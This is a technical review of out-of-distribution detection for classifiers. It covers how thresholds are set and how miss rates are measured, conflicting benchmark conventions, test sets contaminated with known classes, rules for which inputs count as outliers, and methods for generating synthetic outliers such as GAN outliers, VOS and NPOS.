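# Synthetic outliers and human review in out-of-distribution detection: costs and ambiguities

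## The detection problem and the two tools

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input, including inputs that belong to none of them. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them.

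Researchers have worked on versions of this problem under several names, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace interest in anomalies back to 1969 and complain that the separate fields have learned little from one another. They add that all these fields face the same difficulty, because nobody can model every unknown distribution that might turn up.

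Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, illustrate the problem with brain scans. A classifier trained on MRI scans of healthy people and tumour patients sorts new scans into those two groups. If it receives a scan from a patient with Alzheimer's disease, it can only answer "healthy" or "tumour", and both are wrong. New scans of healthy people and tumour patients are ordinary (in-distribution) inputs, because they come from the same distribution as the training data. The Alzheimer's scan is an OOD input, so the system should withhold its answer and a radiologist should read the scan. Builders don't know beforehand what mix of ordinary and OOD inputs the system will receive in use (the deployment distribution), or what share of them will be OOD (the base rate).

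*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition as part of the second release of OpenOOD, a public benchmark for comparing detectors. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if practically all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Each point in this region is an input paired with its correct label. So the Alzheimer's scan qualifies even if it looks much like a healthy one, because no training scan was labelled "Alzheimer's".

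### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one. People usually read the largest share as the classifier's confidence. A classifier with two classes, healthy and tumour, has no share for "neither". A confidence of 99% in "healthy" therefore means only that healthy fits far better than tumour on the features that separated those two groups in training. If the only such feature is whether a mass is present, the classifier will label an Alzheimer's scan, which shows no mass, as healthy with high confidence.

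Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this failure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then showed it dogs. The network labelled the dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence it had on real trucks, so no confidence cut-off could separate the two. By their account, the training worked as intended, because it rewards any features that separate cars from trucks, and dogs may happen to share some of those features.

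### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A detector assigns each input x a score S(x) and flags x when the score reaches a threshold λ. Here, higher scores mean more foreign-looking inputs. Some papers flip the sign so that high scores mean "ordinary", which is equivalent. Many detectors compute the score from a classifier trained only on ordinary data.

The simplest score is softmax confidence, which is the largest softmax probability. The lower it is, the more suspicious the input. The energy score is computed from the raw logits as −log Σ exp(logit), summed over the classes, and higher energy is more suspicious. Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their values. For example, logits of 10 and 5 give the same 99.3% confidence as logits of 3 and −2, but the energies are about −10 and −3, so the second input is more suspicious under the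 energy score.

Feature-distance scores use the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis version averages the features of each training class and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average, giving less weight to directions in which ordinary inputs vary a lot. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

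Any such detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is an OOD input accepted as ordinary, and a false alarm is an ordinary input flagged as OOD. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs with S(x) below λ, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs with S(x) at or above λ. Raising the threshold λ produces more misses and fewer false alarms. In medicine, the two errors are rarely equally serious. Yamada and colleagues point out that a false cancer finding may only trigger further analysis, while a missed cancer can be fatal.

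The literature has no settled names for these errors. Papers report a "false positive rate", usually at the threshold where the "true positive rate" is 95% (written FPR95 or FPR@95), but its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count ordinary inputs as positive in *OpenOOD*, the benchmark's first release. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive in the second release, so FPR95 measures a different error in each. The same difference remains between *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning.

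| Source | What must reach 95% | What "false positive rate" counts | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ordinary inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | miss rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | OOD inputs flagged | ordinary inputs flagged | false-alarm rate |
| *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* | ordinary inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | miss rate |
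| *OOD-RL-Bench* | OOD inputs flagged | ordinary inputs flagged | false-alarm rate |

The choice can greatly change the FPR95 reported for the same detector on the same data. For example, a detector's scores might follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary inputs, and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 on OOD inputs. If 95% of ordinary inputs must pass, the detector misses 43% of the OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is 43%. If it must catch 95% of the OOD inputs, it flags 90% of the ordinary ones, so its FPR95 is 90%.

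Even careful readers can misread the term "false positive rate". *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines it as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for ordinary ones, but connects it with false alarms in the same sentence. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, warn that their positives are the negatives of related work on conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds. From here on, this report uses "miss rate" and "false-alarm rate" instead of "false positive rate", whichever term the source used.

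A third common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

### What a threshold set on ordinary data leaves open

Before deployment, a builder typically has many ordinary examples and few or no OOD ones. The builder usually scores a held-out set of ordinary examples and sets the threshold so that 5% of them fall beyond it. As long as ordinary inputs keep coming from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate will be about 5%. This calculation uses no OOD inputs, so it can't estimate the miss rate.

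The same false-alarm rate can come with very different miss rates, depending on how far OOD scores lie from ordinary ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues draw the two sets of scores as bell curves of equal width, with means four standard deviations apart. On such curves, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate misses just under 1% of OOD inputs. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the same threshold misses 36%, and at one standard deviation it misses 74%, even though the ordinary data and the false-alarm rate have not changed. Vishwakarma and colleagues argue that a small set of OOD examples collected in advance would not guarantee the miss rate either, because the OOD inputs can change after deployment even if the ordinary ones do not.

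The distance between OOD and ordinary inputs therefore matters a great deal, and researchers sort their test sets by it. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly do not. For the brain-scan classifier, the Alzheimer's scan is near-OOD and a photograph of a car would be far-OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, Zhang and colleagues use other small photographs of objects as near-OOD inputs and images of digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD inputs.

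Papers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes a division by similarity of meaning and lists iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living species, as near-OOD for ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues list iNaturalist as far-OOD because ImageNet has so many categories that they grouped datasets by detection difficulty instead of meaning. This is practical, but it makes the claim that detectors do better on far-OOD partly true by definition on ImageNet.

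Reported miss rates are high. Yamada and colleagues cite rates of 32% to 91% on the OpenOOD benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite 60% to 96% from the same benchmark but do not specify a single ordinary dataset, so the two ranges do not necessarily conflict.

Li and colleagues tested 14 models with ImageNet as the ordinary data and three OOD collections. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of OOD images on average. Energy and two other scores computed from the logits also missed more than 60% on average. Better models lowered the miss rate, but it was still high. On the hardest collection, softmax confidence missed 83% with a small older network and 56% with a very large one pre-trained on internet-scale data.

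Language models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and was right 96% of the time on ordinary test data. When they gave it sentence pairs drawn from image captions, all four scores missed at least 95% of the pairs. This is weaker evidence of danger than such a high miss rate would usually be, because the model's three possible answers still apply to caption pairs and it may have judged many of them correctly.

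A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most outliers. With ImageNet as the ordinary data, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 76% for softmax confidence on near-OOD sets and 85% on far-OOD sets. The earlier example of two equal bell curves one standard deviation apart, which had a 74% miss rate, also gives an AUROC of 76%.

Using a more sophisticated score does not reliably help either. Distance to the nearest training examples does better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets (an AUROC of 91% against 88%) but worse on ImageNet's (71% against 76%). *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, an ensemble version of the Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of about 1% on handwritten digits and 94% on photographs of places. Under either definition of FPR95, testing only on digits would have badly misled a builder about how well the score works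 on other kinds of outliers.

Li and colleagues looked into why feature distances fail. They trained a simple linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of OOD images, which builders don't have before deployment. On their hardest collection, the classifier fell more than five AUROC points short of perfect even with features from the largest network. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might reduce it. But the ordinary detectors did clearly worse than this classifier, and much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to those particular OOD images. Builders can't identify the irrelevant features from the ordinary data alone.

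### Synthetic outliers and human reviewers

One response is to generate the missing examples. A synthetic outlier is an artificial example that represents OOD inputs, such as an ordinary image with a patch cut out and pasted back in altered form. The strongest reason to use synthetic outliers is that they give the detector a second class to learn from before deployment, so it doesn't have to draw a boundary using examples from only one side. Results from Li and colleagues suggest how much examples from the other side can help. When they used real OOD images to select the relevant feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. Builders can also generate as many synthetic outliers as they need, and for the brain-scan classifier they could do so before the first patient arrived. One way to use them is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier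 to be uncertain on the outliers while it learns its ordinary task.

The other response is to have the detector send suspicious inputs to expert reviewers, who decide whether each one belongs to the known classes. Reviewers have the advantage of seeing the real inputs. Nobody has to guess in advance that Alzheimer's scans will come, because a radiologist who opens one can recognise it, and the patient gets a competent reading whatever the classifier would have answered. The reviewers' labels can also be used later, for example to adjust the threshold while the system runs. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that a builder could trivially control the miss rate by sending every input to an expert, but the classifier would then serve no purpose. Any workable system sends only some of the inputs, and the misses are, by definition, among those the detector did not flag.

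Both tools substitute available examples for an unknown distribution. Synthetic outliers represent only what their generator can produce. Pasted patches, for example, might teach a detector to notice local oddities in a scan but not the diffuse tissue loss of Alzheimer's disease. Reviewers' labels cover only inputs that have already arrived and that someone selected for review. A hundred labelled Alzheimer's scans contain no example of the next disease to appear in a scan. Li and colleagues say that the examples used to learn an "anything else" class must be representative of the OOD inputs that the system will later meet. They think this is unrealistic in many applications, such as autonomous driving, where the OOD inputs differ each time.

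## Deciding what should be flagged

Generating synthetic outliers and reviewing real inputs both require a rule for what counts as an outlier. Suppose a builder adds artificial fog to clear-weather photographs of streets. If foggy streets count as outliers, the builder uses these pictures to train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions. Otherwise, the builder can keep the original labels and train the classifier to predict them correctly despite the fog. Without a rule, one reviewer might flag a foggy street because the training data contained no fog, while another passes it because it plainly shows a street.

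### Three rules that conflict

One rule, which can be called the source rule, is that an input is an outlier if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This is hard to judge for a single input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no clear step at which the pictures leave the training distribution, and Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training examples are unambiguously inside it. A rare input isn't necessarily an outlier either. Li and colleagues note that it may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, as a tumour in an unusual location could.

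The class rule defines an outlier as an input that belongs to none of the known classes. Most OOD research uses this rule, and a person can apply it by comparing an image with a list of classes. The error rule instead defines an outlier as an input that the deployed model would get wrong.

Some definitions combine these rules. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, counts an input as OOD if its label is absent from the training set or if its feature values lie outside that set. A foggy street could count as OOD because of its feature values alone.

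| Input | Source rule | Class rule | Error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street in fog, after training in clear weather | Flag | Accept, since it is still a street | Flag only if the model misreads it |
| An animal that belongs to no known class | Flag, unless the training source also yields such pictures | Flag | Flag, since every available answer is wrong |
| A known object, blurred | Flag beyond some chosen degree of blur | Accept while a person can still recognise it | Flag only if the model misclassifies it |
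| A known object beside an unknown one | Depends on whether training pictures contain such mixtures | Accept if one known object is enough, otherwise flag | Depends on which object the correct label names |

Rules for what to flag can conflict even in the seemingly easy case of an unknown animal. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that fall outside its 1,000 classes, although the set is supposed to contain only those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". Such a picture belongs to no known class but comes from the same source as the ordinary data, so a rule based on class would flag it and a rule based on source would not.

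*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives a real example of the mixed image, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the picture. A weaker one guessed "squirrel monkey" with so little confidence that the detector rejected the picture. Because the benchmark listed the picture as OOD, it scored the weaker classifier's result as correct and the stronger one's as an error.

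Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from a known class, even in the background. This is a fair way to score detectors on a benchmark but would be a poor rule for the brain-scan classifier. A scan showing both a tumour and Alzheimer's disease would not count as OOD, but a hospital would probably want a radiologist to see it.

### Semantic and covariate shift

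Much of the conflict comes from treating semantic shift and covariate shift alike. A semantic shift changes what the input shows. Under the strict definition used in *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), none of the new inputs' labels appear among the training labels. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. Formally, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, fog makes grey, low-contrast pictures more common, but the correct label for a car in fog is still "car".

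The line between semantic and covariate shift depends on how the builder reads the classes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates dogs from vehicles and receives a cat. If its classes really are "dog" and "vehicle", the cat is a semantic shift. But the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unfamiliar-looking animal. Conversely, Averly and Chao (2023) point out in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that covariate shift becomes semantic if style is part of the label, so that "sketch of a dog" and "photograph of a dog" are different classes.

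Flagging semantic shift discards no correct answers, since none of the classifier's labels fits the image, but flagging covariate shift can discard many. Averly and Chao tested several models on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 36% of them correctly, and a large version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, classified 88% correctly. Flagging every rendition would therefore discard CLIP's correct answers on 88% of the images, while accepting every rendition would let through ResNet-50's wrong answers on 64%.

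The source rule, which counts all renditions as OOD, would also make the better model look like the worse detector. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, softmax confidence accepted 72% of the renditions with ResNet-50 and 96% with CLIP. Under the rule, these figures are miss rates, even though CLIP could classify most of the renditions accepted with it.

This conflict can appear within a single paper. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) recommends that a driving system trained on urban streets raise an alert in bad weather. But it also describes covariate shift as mainly a problem of generalisation (performing correctly on unfamiliar data) and reserves explicit rejection for semantic shift. The two positions are compatible if an alert and a rejection lead to different actions. For example, a car could slow down in fog and keep classifying its surroundings.

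Existing detectors are poorly suited to a builder who wants to flag only new classes. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 75% of images from new classes and measured what share of correctly classified images it also flagged. Among correctly classified images, softmax confidence flagged 18% of ordinary photographs, 42% of renditions and 54% of images with corruptions such as blur and noise. The energy score flagged 19%, 61% and 67%. Reviewers would therefore spend much of their time on altered pictures that the classifier had got right.

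Even a small change to an image can greatly affect how out-of-distribution scores rank it. In one test, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. The energy score ranked the photograph as more ordinary than 99% of the new-class images before the zoom, but 84% afterwards. For two more elaborate scores, the figure fell to about 61%.

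Some of this sensitivity does not depend on what the network has learned. When Yang and colleagues ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, the detectors still identified blurry images as OOD more often than chance, but they did no better than chance on images from new classes.

### Known classes in OOD test sets

Many researchers who built test sets with the class rule misapplied it, though it looks easy to apply. They usually chose classes or whole datasets whose names did not overlap with ImageNet's and assumed that the pictures would not overlap either. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this assumption on 400 random images from each of twelve common test sets.

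| Test set | Images containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The four sets not shown ranged from 20% to 38%. Bitterwolf and colleagues left unclear images out of these percentages, but such images made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

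Some of the contamination came from overlapping class definitions, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest came from objects that happened to be in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a picture labeled "striped". Generated outliers can also be contaminated when the generator produces an ordinary object.

Contamination inflates the miss rates of good detectors. Known classes appear in 57% of Species images, so a perfect detector that accepts 95% of known-class images would still have a recorded miss rate of about 54%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species contained a known object. After they removed the contaminated images, the miss rate on Species fell by 25.6 points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. The original test set therefore understated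 the Mahalanobis score's performance relative to softmax confidence by 7.6 points.

They then built a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five ImageNet predictions shown beside it as a reminder. If they could see any part of a known object, or were unsure, they left the image out. Some decisions required research, such as the one to exclude photographs of Sumatran orangutans. ImageNet's class lists both the general word "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits only the general name.

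To build a test set with new classes but as little covariate shift as possible, Yang and colleagues took pictures from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. They removed any class that contains a known class or is part of one, and then compared 13,831 pairs of neighbouring classes by eye. They dropped "aqualung", for instance, because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a known class. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, and a final review of the images took another six. The result, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

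On this set, the advantage of newer detectors over softmax confidence nearly disappeared. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the comparison set, OpenImage-O, and the ViM score, which combines logits and features. ASH-B, another recent method, simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 13 networks, and the last column uses the error rule instead of the class rule.

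| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Model errors, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |

ASH-B fell from first to sixth among the nine methods tested. Contamination can explain little of this, since only 4.9% of OpenImage-O was contaminated. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to covariate shift, because OpenImage-O's pictures come from a different source than ImageNet's. They found that ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures, while ASH-B tends to flag pictures that look like text, and OpenImage-O seems to have more of these. So part of the methods' apparent skill at recognising new classes was an ability to recognise a different photo collection.

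When cleaning ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues excluded animals because the categories for living things overlap inconsistently, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a detector can recognize unknown animals as OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided a change of source differently, by taking all their images from ImageNet itself. Every combination of classifier and detector they tried missed more than half of these images at a 5% false-alarm rate. But ImageNet's annotators had already misjudged these images, so they are probably harder than most OOD inputs that a deployed system would receive.

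### How often people disagree

Few data exist on how often people disagree about whether an input is OOD, and the best come from the same project. An earlier team had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave these to two trained annotators, who worked independently and could choose "OOD", "known class" or "ambiguous". For each image, the annotators had a description from a language model, a reverse image search and lists of similar-looking ImageNet classes. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three could agree.

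| Earlier team's verdict | Images | OOD | Known class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| All | 2,597 | 25% | 37% | 38% |

The first row is the most worrying. Among images that the earlier team had judged to show no known class, the new annotators found a known class in almost as many as they confirmed had none. However, the two teams had different evidence, and these images were among the hardest in the set. Both annotators could agree that an image was ambiguous, so the 38% in the last row is not a disagreement rate. They also had to name what an OOD image showed, so an object that clearly belonged to no known class but was impossible to identify counted as ambiguous. The ambiguous images make up 2% of all 50,000 images.

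An image can contain a known class even when two annotators agree that it is OOD. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label each OpenImage-O candidate and kept only those that both judged OOD, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known classes in 4.9% of the images they sampled from it.

Another approach treats disagreement among annotators as evidence that an image is out of distribution. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) describes annotators who must assign a known class to every image. If no class fits, they can only guess, so their answers will differ. This works less well when an unknown object resembles one known class, because annotators might all choose that class, as when they call a Galápagos fur seal a sea lion. They might also disagree about a violin that looks like a viola, even if both are known classes.

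### Flagging whatever the model gets wrong

The error rule avoids many of these arguments. Averly and Chao label an input +1 if the model classifies it correctly and −1 if it doesn't, whatever the cause. A foggy street is then acceptable for a robust model and an outlier for a fragile one, and nobody has to decide how much fog makes an image an outlier.

The rule also matches what most builders care about, since a detector can be perfect under the other rules and still let many errors through. Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that flags every OOD image and accepts every ordinary one. In more than half of their tests with new classes, it missed over 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. The share of missed errors would be much higher where OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the classifier is 95% accurate on the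 rest, a perfect OOD detector misses about 83% of all errors.

The main objection is that the labels become outdated when the model changes. For example, ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. In Averly and Chao's tests, ResNet-50 got none of them right, so every image would be labeled "flag". The large CLIP model got 71% right, so a builder who switched to it would have to reverse 71% of the labels. Synthetic outliers made to represent one model's mistakes have the same problem, because the next model may handle them well.

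Replacing a model can also change an image's label from acceptable to outlier. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected much like the original, ResNet-50 was 72% accurate and a smaller CLIP model 60%. Switching from ResNet-50 to the CLIP model would turn at least 12% of the images into outliers, even though the CLIP model does better on renditions and sketches.

Builders can reduce this problem by storing the correct class of each reviewed input instead of just the verdict "flag" or "accept". After retraining, they run the new model on the stored inputs and compute the verdicts again. This takes little computing time, but reviewers must supply a class for every input, which is more work than answering yes or no.

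Another difficulty is that the error rule gives misread ordinary inputs and foreign ones the same label. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) argues that the best strategy has to trade off catching misclassified inputs against separating ordinary from OOD ones, and criticises existing methods for reducing both to a single score. Results on ImageNet-OOD support this argument. Using the largest logit instead of softmax confidence improved the detection of new classes by 0.7 points but worsened the detection of model errors by 2.8. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, which more often passed as safe under the largest logit.

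A model can also be correct by luck. A two-class model that guesses will be right about half the time, and the error rule counts those correct guesses as acceptable. This may do no harm for a single reviewed scan, but a builder who sees a run of correct answers from a new scanner could wrongly conclude that the model works on it.

### Writing a usable rule

None of the three rules is enough by itself for a deployed system, so the builder has to write one for the application. A good starting point is the system's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that an input can be OOD for the model and still lie inside this domain. If a car is meant to drive in fog but its training data contained none, the builder needs to add foggy examples. If the car is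 not meant to drive in fog, it should hand over control or stop when it encounters fog.

The rule should therefore list which shifts matter and which don't. For the brain-scan classifier, it might include other diseases and new scanners but exclude small differences in brightness. It should also give borderline examples with decisions, such as a scan showing two conditions, or a series of increasingly blurred scans marked at the point where reviewers should start flagging. Bitterwolf and colleagues' experience with orangutans suggests that class names alone leave too many cases undecided.

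Reviewers also need an "unsure" option, because forcing a choice would hide the ambiguity that Rozumnyi and colleagues found. Finally, each label should lead to a specific action. If two labels lead to the same action, reviewers may not need to tell them apart. A rule for the brain-scan classifier might look like this:

| Label | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Known condition, familiar appearance | A tumour on the usual scanner | Release the classifier's answer if it is correct, otherwise correct it |
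| Known condition, changed appearance | A tumour on a new scanner | A radiologist checks the answer, and the builder adds the scan to the retraining data with its correct class |
| Other condition present | Alzheimer's disease, with or without a tumour | A radiologist reads the scan, and the builder stores it as an OOD example |
| Unsure | A scan too blurred to judge | A second radiologist reads it, and the builder keeps it out of training until they agree |

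This rule makes a new scanner a reason for review without training the model to treat every scan from it as an outlier. It also separates the scan with two conditions from ordinary tumour scans, which Bitterwolf and colleagues' benchmark rule would not do.

Researchers usually drop ambiguous images from their test sets, but a builder should count them. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 inputs that the detector accepted and label 20 of them OOD and 10 unsure. Between 2% and 3% of the sample is then OOD. Dropping the unsure cases would give a figure of 2.0% and hide the possibility that the share is as high as 3%.

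## Generating synthetic outliers

A builder who wants to generate outliers needs a rule for what to flag and also has to guess where real outliers will lie relative to the ordinary data. Each generation method is based on a different guess. Some methods work in pixel space and produce images, while others work in feature space and produce only lists of features. These lists take almost no compute to generate, but nobody can check them against the written rule because there is no image to look at.

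### Noise and distortion

The easiest synthetic outliers to generate are random noise and badly damaged copies of ordinary images. In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2023) damage medical images in two ways. One method strongly alters an image's appearance and geometry, then cuts the image into 16 patches and shuffles them. The other passes the image through a large random filter, which scrambles its local texture.

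These outliers are useful if real outliers look nothing like ordinary images, as when someone sends a skin photograph to the brain-scan classifier by mistake. They are a poor substitute for an Alzheimer's scan, in which every part of the brain is in its normal place. The damage also has to be severe, because a slightly blurred tumour scan still shows a tumour, and labelling it an outlier would train the detector to flag inputs that meet the class rule.

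### Generated images near the boundary

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, argue that outliers close to the ordinary data are the most useful. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, they scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide and trained a classifier to be uncertain on them. The classifier was still overconfident in empty areas near the classes. When they instead put 100 outliers in a square only 40 units wide, the classifier was confident on the two classes and uncertain across the rest of the large square.

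To produce such outliers for images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G makes images, and a discriminator D tries to tell them from ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues added a term that depends on the classifier:

min over G, max over D:  β · E_G[KL(U ‖ P(y|x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

E_G and E_in are averages over generated and ordinary images, and D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is ordinary. KL measures how far the classifier's output P(y|x) is from U, which gives every class the same probability. The first term is therefore small when the classifier gives the classes similar probabilities, and it pushes the generated images away from the known classes. The other terms penalise the generator when the discriminator can tell its images from ordinary ones, which keeps them close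 to the ordinary data. Together, the terms should produce images at the edge of the ordinary data, and the weight β sets the balance between them.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found two problems with this approach. First, when they trained both the generator and the classifier from scratch on two-dimensional data, the generated points lay near the classes but covered only part of the boundary and varied little. Lee and colleagues had used a classifier already trained on outliers near the boundary, so their generator could recover what the classifier had learned. Vernekar and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for images, which have many more dimensions.

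They also showed that a classifier that is uncertain near the boundary isn't necessarily uncertain farther out. Most modern classifiers are piecewise linear, so along a straight line away from the data, each logit eventually changes at a constant rate, and the softmax probability of the fastest-growing logit approaches 100%. Pixel values have limits, but confidence may become high before an image reaches them. In the two-dimensional experiments, a classifier trained on outliers close to the classes was very confident about many points farther out. Training on outliers spread over the whole area solved the problem, as did giving the nearby outliers their own class.

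GAN outliers have also given unstable results. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a miss rate of 37% with one network architecture and 84% with another. Without synthetic outliers, the energy score had miss rates of 33% and 27%, so the GAN made detection worse in both cases. All miss rates in this section are for a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Sampling unlikely features

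Du and colleagues avoided generating images altogether. Their method, Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), rests on the assumption that the features of each class form a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and that outliers lie in its tails. During training, the method keeps a running store of recent features from each class. From these it estimates a mean μ̂ₖ for each class k and one covariance matrix Σ̂, which describes how features vary together and is the same for all classes. The outliers for class k are draws v from its Gaussian with a density below a small cut-off ε:

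Vₖ = { v ~ N(μ̂ₖ, Σ̂) : (2π)^(−m/2) |Σ̂|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (v − μ̂ₖ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (v − μ̂ₖ)) < ε }

Here m is the number of features. The exponent contains half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, so the rule keeps only draws for which that distance is unusually large. Du and colleagues draw 10,000 points per class and keep the least likely one, instead of choosing ε directly.

Even the least likely draw is only slightly farther from the mean than a typical one. With 1,024 Gaussian features, a typical draw is about 32 units from the mean in Mahalanobis distance, and the farthest of 10,000 is about 35. VOS outliers therefore form a thin layer just outside the bulk of each class, if the class is Gaussian. If its features form a crescent instead, the fitted Gaussian also covers the empty space inside the curve, and VOS will not place outliers there.

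The timing matters too, because early in training the network has not yet separated the classes. Du and colleagues added outliers only in the last third of training. When they kept more draws per class, the AUROC fell from 83% with one draw to 74% with ten. But the miss rate varied erratically (70% with four draws and 60% with eight), so chance probably explains part of the difference. The outliers in this test were noisy copies of ordinary images, which the class rule would mostly accept.

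*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) dropped the Gaussian assumption. Its method, NPOS, measures the distance from each ordinary example's features to its k-th nearest neighbour and selects the most isolated examples as boundary points. It then makes several noisy copies of each boundary point and keeps the one farthest from the ordinary data as a synthetic outlier. This works for classes of any shape, but it treats isolated training examples as the edge of the distribution. Training examples of a rare kind of tumour would also be isolated, so the method might surround them with outliers.

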